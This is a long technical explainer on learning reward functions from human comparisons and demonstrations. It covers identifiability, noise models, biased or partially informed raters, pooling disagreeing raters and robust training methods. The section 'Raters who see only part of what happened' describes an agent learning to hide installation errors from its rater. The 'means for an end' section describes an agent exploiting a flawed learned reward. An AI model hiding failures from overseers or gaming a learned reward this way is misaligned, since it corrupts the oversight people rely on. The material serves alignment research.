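| Hall to garden | 2 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Garden to dock | 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |

The returns are now 8 and 5.5. Both are lower by 1, the potential of the hall. The bonus for entering the kitchen cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only the potential of the starting point affects the total. The robot gets the original reward for docking and the shaped reward for entering the kitchen, but the kitchen route leads by 2.5 under both. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change the best policy in any environment.

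### What each kind of data leaves open

Someone who watches an optimal robot always go through the kitchen learns that the kitchen route has the higher return, but the garden route could be worth 6.5 or −1,000. Every reward function that makes the same actions best remains possible. The observer can therefore copy the robot's policy in the same building, but can't tell how bad a mistake would be. Ruling out other reward functions also requires assuming that an optimal agent sometimes takes each of its equally good actions. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

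A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more than one who never does. If the choices follow the logistic curve, the demonstrator takes the kitchen route with probability σ(2.5), or 92%, and the learner can infer the gap of 2.5 from that frequency. The learner still cannot detect potential shaping. It also cannot tell how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, because the demonstrator's choices depend only on the average.

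Noisy comparisons of whole runs determine the reward function up to potential shaping in which every starting point has the same potential. If the oracle can also compare fragments of any length, including zero, these comparisons determine the reward exactly. An empty fragment has zero reward, so the oracle prefers a single step with reward r over an empty fragment with probability σ(r), which gives r directly. However, few raters could say whether a clip is better than no clip.

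| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any that keep the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an agent with logistic noise | Potential shaping; dividing an action's reward differently between its outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting points | Yes |
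| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | A change of scale; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero | Not always |

All five kinds of data also leave open the rewards of steps that the agent can never take.

For the email assistant, a run is a single reply, and raters compare replies only to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards changes no comparison. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two rewards rank all assistants alike exactly when they differ by such constants and an overall positive scale. The constants are harmless because the assistant does not choose its prompts. The scale is also harmless if the designers only want the policy with the highest reward, but it matters if they add a penalty λ for leaving π0.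 In the earlier example with λ = 1, doubling r̂ would raise the probability of the honest reply from 0.50 to about 0.75. The learner can determine the scale from Bradley-Terry comparisons only if it knows how consistent the oracle is.

### Why mistakes help

Surprisingly, noiseless comparisons come last in the table. Suppose a task has three outcomes, A, B and C, worth 0, 1 and 10, and the agent must choose between B for certain and a coin toss that gives A or C. The toss is worth 5 on average, so the agent should toss. If the outcomes were worth 0, 9 and 10, it should take B. An oracle that never errs prefers C to B and B to A in both cases, however many times it is asked. The learner therefore has to guess which case it faces, and a wrong guess loses 4 on average.

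If an oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model, a learner can quickly tell whether B is worth 1 more than A or 9 more. The oracle prefers B 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 99.99% of the time if it is 9, so a single vote for A is about 2,200 times as probable in the first case. Ten straight wins for B would happen only 4% of the time with a gap of 1, so they would make the learner fairly sure that the gap is 9.

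*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the choice of whom to ask, and finds that the less consistent oracle is often the better choice. Its oracles prefer the better option with probability σ(β × gap), where a higher β means a more consistent oracle and the learner knows each oracle's β in advance. One answer gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability of a correct answer. For any gap, this is highest when β × gap is about 2.4, so the most informative oracle errs about 8% of the time. With a gap of 1, an oracle with β = 10 errs once in 22,000 answers and gives only about a hundredth as much information per answer as the most informative oracle. A more consistent oracle is still preferable for finding out which option is better. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves a similar result for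 behaviour: behaviour with logistic noise can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the learner models the noise correctly.

### Large gaps and the shape of the noise

The coin-toss example works because one of its gaps is small. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a bet with no small gap. The agent can play safe for 0, or take an even chance of winning r or losing 10. It should bet if r is 11 and play safe if r is 9. An oracle with logistic noise would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 answers if r is 11, and about once in 8,000 if r is 9. In 25,000 answers, the learner would expect 0.4 such answers if r is 11 and 3 if r is 9. The reward is identifiable in theory, but hardly anyone could collect enough answers to identify it this way.

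Intermediate outcomes make large reward gaps easier to measure. Estimating a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 direct comparisons. With nine outcomes evenly spaced between the original two, the learner could instead measure ten gaps of 1 with about 200 answers each, about 2,000 in total, and add them up. This only works if such outcomes exist and the oracle can compare them.

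Lopsided answers also make predictions fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. Two models fit the data almost equally well. One puts A's chance against C at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. For A against B, a pair missing from the data, the second model predicts an even contest, while the first gives A a chance of more than 99%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

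The method also depends on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that logistic noise reveals the size of the gaps between rewards and that many other kinds do not. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to determine if the learner does not know the curve relating rewards to choice probabilities. Some curves hide the size of the gaps even when the learner knows them. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers an oracle that prefers a to b with probability r(a) / (r(a) + r(b)), so its answers depend only on the ratio of the rewards. If the replies to one prompt are worth 1 and 2 and those to another are worth 100 and 200, the better reply wins 67% of the time in both cases, and the learner cannot tell that the gap is a hundred times larger for the second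 prompt.

### Trade-offs between prompts

An assistant that could give every prompt its best reply would only need to know how the replies to each prompt rank. Real assistants have limited capacity and can move only a limited distance from π0, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test prompts while training a model by direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

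They prove that noiseless comparisons cannot settle such trade-offs. The proof uses two assistants, one better on a medical question and the other better on a question of style. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method must give both developers the same assistant, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

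Zhao and colleagues quantify the loss by modeling a pretrained assistant as a set of strategies and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt, with too little capacity to treat every prompt separately. For any pretrained assistant and any training method, there is a true reward for which the result, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, but they argue that it resembles a real one. Backtracking, where a reasoning model goes back to check its work, makes the model slower on easy problems and more reliable on hard ones. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare pairs of correct solutions, one with backtracking and one without, it mostly preferred the one without. Comparisons give this small inconvenience the same weight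 as a serious error that backtracking prevents on a hard problem.

The learner can instead ask about the size of rewards, for example by having the oracle compare B for certain against a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Even an oracle that never errs reveals how much B is worth this way. If A is worth 0 and C is worth 10, the oracle switches to the gamble at p = 0.1 when B is worth 1 and at p = 0.9 when B is worth 9. Halving the range of p after each answer locates B's worth to within 1% of the distance from A to C in seven questions. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons of gambles between whole runs determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping and steps the agent cannot take, which is enough to find the best policy.

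Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one reply with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The raters said that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing between replies. In a test with models that differed on only three prompts, the raters could also say which whole model they preferred. Training on the amounts led to that model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices alone. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, instead infer the strength of a preference from indirect signals such as how quickly people answer and how much they agree. Zhao and colleagues point out that a learner may need only a few numerical scores alongside its comparisons. By a result from voting theory, the number of scores needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of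 the number of strategies.

### Tasks of variable length

Tasks that can end early create another problem, which noise does not solve. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal three steps away. Going straight there returns −3, and wandering for ten steps returns −10. If the reward is +1 per step instead, wandering returns +10, and the robot gets the highest return by never reaching the goal.

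Knox and colleagues show that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish these two rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cn to the total of each n-step clip, so the difference between the two totals stays the same. A two-step clip of the robot walking towards the goal and one of it walking away both total −2 under one reward and +2 under the other, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split under either reward.

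This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the reward completely, because their fragments can differ in length. Adding a constant to the reward is also harmless in a task that never ends, because it is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. In a task that ends, the potential must drop to zero at the end, so adding a constant is no longer potential shaping. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often make every run last equally long. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, learning failed badly when they did not correct for it.

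Knox and colleagues propose a different model of the oracle, in which it compares clips by how much each choice loses relative to acting optimally from that point on. Walking towards the goal loses nothing, and walking two steps directly away loses 4, counting the two wasted steps and the two needed to return. They prove that if the oracle answers this way, unlimited comparisons determine the best policies, with or without noise, because the clips that lose nothing are exactly the optimal ones.

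To test whether people judge clips by lost reward, the researchers taught 50 participants a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. The lost-reward model predicted the answers somewhat better than the sum of rewards did, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. It also led to a near-optimal policy more often when the learner had only about 20 to 90 answers. With all the data, both models did well. The evidence covers one game whose rewards the participants had learned in dollars beforehand, and the model assumes that raters recognise good play. Fitting it also takes a lot of computation, because the learner needs the best achievable return under each candidate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge clips by either total reward or lost reward. When the learner fitted the usual sum of rewards,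 answers from people trained to add up rewards often failed to produce a near-optimal policy, while answers from people trained to judge lost reward could produce a good one.

Comparing single steps also gives no information about the discount factor γ. Knox and colleagues note that a one-step clip contains no later reward to discount, so the learner has to choose γ on other grounds. A reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 with γ = 0.9, which is more than a reward of 5 now, but only 3.6 with γ = 0.6.

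### Using the reward somewhere else

So far, the agent has acted in the environment where the learner collected its data. Now suppose a robot learns from demonstrations on dry stairs, where it falls 10% of the time, and then acts in a building with wet stairs, where it falls half the time. The true reward is 10 for a safe descent and −50 for a fall, so taking the dry stairs is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The demonstrations depend only on that average, so they fit equally well with a false reward of −20 for a safe descent and 220 for a fall, which also averages 4. On the wet stairs, the true reward averages −20 but the false one averages 100, so a robot that learned the false reward would take the stairs.

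Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some actions have different outcome probabilities in two environments, then for any values assigned to those actions, some reward fits the true one perfectly in the first environment and gives the actions exactly those values in the second. The result covers every kind of data that depends on the reward only through the average value of each action, including demonstrations by optimal and noisy agents.

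The theorem places no limit on how large the false rewards can be. For the stairs to look worth 100 when the chance of falling rises only from 10% to 11%, the reward would have to be 8,644 for falling and −956 for a safe descent. If the learner knows that all rewards lie between −50 and 50, this rise in the chance of falling can change the average reward by at most 1. A small change in the environment is therefore much less dangerous when the rewards are bounded.

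The proof also requires that the reward can depend on the next state, as it does when a fall and a safe descent have different rewards. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the problem disappears, because every outcome of an action then has the same reward. The email assistant's reward is of this kind, since it depends on the prompt and the reply. For the robot, such a reward would mean that people care whether it chose the stairs but not whether it fell. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by treating "has fallen" as a state with its own reward, but they then need data about that state.

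The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of observed runs, because a rater who watches the robot fall can compare the fall with a safe descent. These comparisons still leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping, but that does not affect the best policy in any environment with the same discount factor. However, if the robot can do things in the new building that were impossible in the old one, data from the old building do not constrain the rewards for those things.

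Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone when each can detect changes to the reward that the other misses. For example, the average value of each action rules out potential shaping but does not show how the action's reward is divided between outcomes. The total returns of whole runs show the reward for each outcome but leave some potential shaping possible. Within a single environment, though, most sources miss similar changes, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. In the stairs example, the dry building gives the equation 0.9a + 0.1b = 4, where a is the reward for a safe descent and b the reward for a fall. The wet building gives 0.5a + 0.5b = −20, and together the two equations give a = 10 and b = −50.

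## When the oracle errs in ways the learner does not expect

So far, the learner has mostly had a correct model of how the oracle errs. If its model is wrong, it can settle on the wrong reward function even when a correct model would have led it to the true one.

### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose raters compare two replies, A and B, and 60% of their answers favour A. A may be better, and the raters right 60% of the time. Or B may be better, and the raters wrong 60% of the time, perhaps because A contains an invented excuse that reads well. Any given sequence of answers is equally likely in both cases, so collecting more answers can't show which reply is better.

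The learner ends up choosing A with the same probability, q, in both worlds. It therefore chooses the worse reply with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, and one of these is at least 0.5. If the replies' true rewards differ by 1, the learner's expected regret is at least 0.5 in one of the worlds, however many questions it asks.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the better option always wins more than half the time, which rules out the second world. After 10,000 answers, a learner that uses the model will put A ahead by 0.41, give or take 0.02, in either world. Designers can test the assumption with questions whose answers they already know. But the test only helps if the raters err on those questions as they do on the others, and if the designers think to include invented excuses.

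Knowing which questions the raters misjudge isn't enough either. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a similar pair of worlds, in which the raters are biased on some prompts and the learner can find out which. Under the paper's definitions, the raters give the same answers in both worlds, because the better reply and the direction of the bias both flip and the two changes cancel. The learner therefore can't tell the worlds apart, however many questions it asks, unless it also knows which way the bias leans. The paper derives a number of questions after which a majority vote on those prompts should identify the right world, but the derivation wrongly treats the answers as different in the two worlds.

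### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The same problem arises for an observer who sees everything a person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and plan well. The player may instead want to lose but have a planner that gets everything backwards, and so pick the moves that someone trying to win would pick. Or the player may want nothing and make these moves out of habit. All three descriptions predict every move. In general, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

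An agent can do very badly if it relies on evidence that rules out neither a reward function R nor its negation −R. For any policy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't identify the true reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Given a program for the true pair, a few extra lines can reverse both the reward and the planner, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines can also run the planner, record what it does and output a planner that does the same whatever the reward. Explaining the behaviour as habit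 therefore takes a program at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

The true pair is probably much longer than that, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for this is qualitative. All the results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest.

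Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept the usual reply that some assumptions about people are reasonable. People judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Assuming that people get what they want more often than by chance is enough to rule out the explanation that the chess player wants to lose.

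Such weak assumptions do not resolve the harder cases. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week might enjoy the anticipation or might misjudge the odds, and sensible observers disagree about which. Standards of rationality also vary. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

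### When a nearly right model is good enough

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains one theorem suggesting that it may not and another suggesting that it does. Both theorems concern learning from demonstrations, not comparisons. The learner assumes that a person with reward parameters θ follows a policy π̃, when the person follows π*, and computes the maximum likelihood estimate of θ under π̃. The error in the model is the KL divergence KL(π*‖π̃).

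The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any demonstrations and any assumed model, the true policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every situation and for every θ, while the squared error in the learned parameters is still more than half the largest possible.

An example adapted from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people with parameter θ get the highest reward for numbers near θ. The learner sees one person choose 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the learner's model predicts to pick any given number in a band around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. They still pick a number in the band only about once in 1,600 choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But a learner that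 knew about this tendency would conclude from the same demonstration that θ is below 0.001.

The quirk is tailored to the data, and the second theorem excludes quirks of this kind. It assumes that policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that, as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability follows a single-peaked curve that bends downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Under this condition,

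E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(π*‖π̃),

where θ̃ is the learner's estimate, θ* is the estimate it would have made with the right model, and the divergence is an average over the situations the person meets.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ that maximizes the average log-probability its model assigns to the behaviour. No policy scores higher on this measure than the true one, which beats the assumed model at θ* by exactly the KL divergence, so θ̃ can beat θ* by at most that amount. Because the average log-probability peaks at θ̃ with curvature at least c, a point at distance d from θ̃ must score at least (c/2)d² lower. Therefore, if d is the distance between θ̃ and θ*, (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence.

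In Hong and colleagues' intuitive description of the condition, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. They also give a simple navigation problem in which this fails, although it seems natural. The size of c also matters. For logistic choices between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better one. The factor 2/c is about 10 if reward gaps never exceed 1, but about 300 if they reach 5.

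Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated demonstrators with known biases. Some moved through a grid with lava, a nearby reward of 1 and a distant reward of unknown size. They either underestimated how often they would be blown off course or discounted later rewards too steeply. Others played a version of the video game Lunar Lander, in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. They either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to play. In all these tests, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

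To test this with real people, the researchers recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modeled them as a mixture of near-perfect play and the imitated play, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the share of imitated play rose. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the learner only had to infer one number, and the better models were built from the same recordings used to represent the players.

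### Mistaking a means for an end

A small error in the reward can still lead to poor decisions. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, not the regret, because some environments amplify small differences between two rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs such an environment from the common human habit of choosing things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that cannot tell which is true might cook more vegetables for someone who dislikes them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

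Their environment has a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a reward of M. In each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the intermediate state with probability ε. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

Let ε = 1/15 and M = 20. An agent that always moves on spends 15 steps on average in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible.

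Now suppose raters compare pairs of single steps that start from the same state, and judge each step by the prospects of the state it leads to. The goal gives a reward of 20, but collecting it takes a step that would otherwise have earned 1.12 on average, so the goal is worth 18.9 more than the common state. The intermediate state is one step before the goal and gives a reward of −1, so it is worth 18.9 − 1 − 1.12, or 16.8, more than the common state. The learner assumes the raters are judging immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons connecting all the states, the learner will learn these prospects as if they were rewards.

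| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent trained on the learned reward can collect 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state, whereas going round the cycle would earn it only (16.8 + 18.9) / 17, or about 2.1 per step. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can do.

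A smaller mistake would also trap the agent. If the learned reward were correct except in the intermediate state, any reward above 1.25 there (a sixteenth of the reward at the goal) would be enough. If the learned reward were a weighted average of true rewards and prospects, a weight of about 13% on prospects would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that the weight needed shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach.

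Potential shaping would not create this trap, because it would also subtract the bonus, which the learner in the example only adds. With prospects as the potential, each step spent in the intermediate state would add 16.8 and subtract 16.8, leaving the true reward of −1.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in agents that other researchers trained on Atari games in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to a cure. In each case, the agent can repeat the step before the goal but can reach the goal at most once. Their theorems cover only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards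 to mix rewards and prospects less neatly.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also go wrong because they lack information. A person who asks an agent to install software usually sees a log, and the agent can affect what appears in it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, guesses the rest, and compares runs by the return they expect given that guess. The rater otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. If the same events always produce the same log, a learner that wrongly assumes the rater sees everything will learn from unlimited comparisons how good each run looks to the rater.

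Suppose an agent has to install a package, and the installation works half the time. The true return is 6 if the package works, −5 if the installation fails with an error message and 0 if the agent skips it. Turning off error messages lowers the true return by 1 whether or not the installation works. A rater who sees a success message assumes that the agent left error messages on. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the installation failed with error messages off and an 80% chance that the agent skipped it. A hidden failure is worth −6, so the rater values an empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

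| What the agent does | True expected return | Expected return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.4 |

Training on the rater's answers produces an agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The rater overestimates the agent's policy more than they would overestimate the best policy, so the agent's policy looks better. The rater would not reward hiding if they thought an empty log meant a hidden failure at least five times out of six.

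Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and normally leaves no message, but the rater thinks an empty log means success only 30% of the time. The rater then values the empty log at 1.8. If the agent prints a long, unwanted log, which lowers the reward by 1, it appears to earn 5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

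They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, the truly best policy does not look best, and the policy that looks best is not truly best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how often the agent hides errors and reasons perfectly from that, but this is unrealistic.

A learner could instead model what the rater sees and believes. Lang and colleagues show that this is enough to recover the true returns in the example with the long log. It is not enough in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If the rater thinks that 10% of successes involved hiding, the comparisons reveal only 0.9a + 0.1b, where a is the value of a success with error messages left on and b is the value of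 one with them turned off. The true values, a = 6 and b = 5, give 5.9, but so do a = −4 and b = 95, and a learner that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to hide errors.

In four simulated tests, a learner that modelled the rater's limited view found the best policy three times, and one that assumed the rater saw everything never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's answers did not fully determine the returns. They also prove that a small error in the beliefs the learner assumes the rater holds causes a proportionally small error in the returns, but only when the answers do determine the returns. Nobody knows what raters believe about everything an agent might have done. It may be more realistic to combine many easily collected judgements from partial logs with a few judgements from complete records, which take more effort.

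### Pooling people who disagree

Sometimes the raters have all the information but the learner does not. It may not know who gave each answer or which instructions they were following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information *hidden context*. Its main example is an assistant that helps American school pupils apply to college. Suppose 80% of users come from wealthier families and find information about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students, slightly annoying, with a value of −1. The other 20% need the information, which has a value of 20 for them. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the assistant should include it. But 80% of comparisons favor the reply without it, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for replies that mention the grant.

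Processing the comparisons differently would not solve this. If the wealthier users disliked the information by 20 and the poorer users gained only 1 from it, the average value would be −15.8, but users would give exactly the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context.

When raters compare every pair of options equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This ranking can conflict with the majority's preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. B scores 0.7 and A scores 0.6, so the model ranks B first even though 60 raters prefer A.

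| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to each of the other replies, but the learner ranks B first. Without C, A would have come first, so the winner depends on a reply that nobody ranks first. Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60 who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward learning inherits these known weaknesses of the Borda count, and warns that averaging can erase rare but important preferences.

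One advantage of the Borda count is that a few people with extreme views cannot dominate it, because it depends on how each rater ranks the options and ignores how strongly they feel. Another is that it ranks options in the same order as their average values when each option's deviations from its average are independent and follow the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise meets this condition, so it does little harm.

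Hidden context can also come from the designers' instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, half the labels record which reply was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

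One remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each reply, which is wide when some raters liked the reply and others hated it. Scoring each reply by a value near the bottom of its distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method can detect disagreement among raters without identifying them, but the designers still have to decide whose view should count.

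### Defences and what they assume

Some methods offer guarantees against errors of unknown form, provided the errors are limited in size. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, assume that each answer has a probability α, below one half, of coming from an arbitrary source. The rest follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the regret of one existing algorithm, measured against a policy that the data cover well, is at most of order

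κ × (√(log|Π| / M) + α),

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and κ depends on coverage and on the range of the rewards. The first term shrinks as the number of comparisons M grows, but the second does not. The best previous bound had √α in place of α. If one answer in a hundred is corrupt, that reduces the second term from 0.1 to 0.01. Apart from κ, no method can improve on this rate.

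The case of two options shows why the loss is proportional to α. Suppose 5% of answers are corrupt (α = 0.05) and all of them favour the worse option. The better option then loses the majority only if it would otherwise have won less than 52.6% of the time, which means the reward gap is below about 0.105. Corruption can reverse the majority only when the two rewards are close, so the loss is small, but collecting more data will not remove it. Random errors at a known rate, such as deliberate flips that protect the raters' privacy, only raise the number of answers needed.

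The algorithm doesn't need to know α. It fits the answers by minimising squared error to limit the damage a single corrupt answer can do. Weng and colleagues leave open whether the usual log-likelihood has a similar guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the set of policies contains the best one for a version of the problem that penalises moving away from π0. A larger practical concern is that κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It includes a factor of about 7 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 5. With the wider range, the guarantee would mean little unless α were tiny.

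Another approach is to prepare for the worst oracle in a set. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that the ideal oracle's preference probability is within ρ of the observed one on every question, and choose the policy that minimises the worst possible loss over all such oracles. As in direct preference optimisation, the policy implies a reward gap between any two replies, here λ times the difference in how much it has raised their log-probabilities from those under π0. If the implied gap is g, the policy's log-loss is |g| higher when the reply with the lower implied reward wins. The worst oracle makes that outcome more likely by ρ, which adds ρ|g| to the expected loss. The robust method is therefore ordinary training with an extra penalty of ρ times the average |g|, which discourages moving away from π0.

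In a simulation with 12 possible replies per prompt, Li and colleagues biased the oracle towards a certain style, which shifted its preferences by up to 7.5 percentage points. The robust method had a slightly lower worst-case loss than ordinary training, 0.6932 against 0.6960. But its loss on the ideal oracle's answers was 0.6931, the same as a policy would get by giving each reply in every comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. The robust method penalises the average difference in log-probability changes, which was 0.0025 for its policy and 0.49 for ordinary training. The robust policy was safe mainly because it had barely changed from π0. Ordinary training had not learned much either, with a loss of 0.6923 on the ideal oracle's answers.

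The designers must also choose ρ without knowing how wrong the oracle is. Li and colleagues suggest picking it with validation data, but some errors are too large for any permitted value. In the email example, the honest reply has a true reward 3 higher than the one that invents an illness, so raters who knew the truth would choose it 95% of the time. The deceived raters chose it 40% of the time. The set of oracles includes the right one only if ρ is at least 0.55, but the method requires ρ below 0.4 here to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues' guarantee does not apply either, because at least 58% of the answers to this question would have to be corrupt. Checking whether anyone was ill would help more than either method.

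## How reward error changes the policy that is chosen

Every learned reward contains some error, because the learner had too few answers, asked the wrong questions or used an incorrect model of the oracle. How much true reward the agent loses depends on which replies the error affects and on how hard training pushes the agent towards high scores.

### Where regret comes from

Write V(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and V̂(π) for its expected learned reward. Let π* be the policy with the highest V and π̂ the policy with the highest V̂. Then the regret of π̂ is

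V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

≤ 2 × the largest error of r̂ on any reply.

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantities. The middle bracket cannot be positive because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂, so the second line drops it. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which r̂ underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one.

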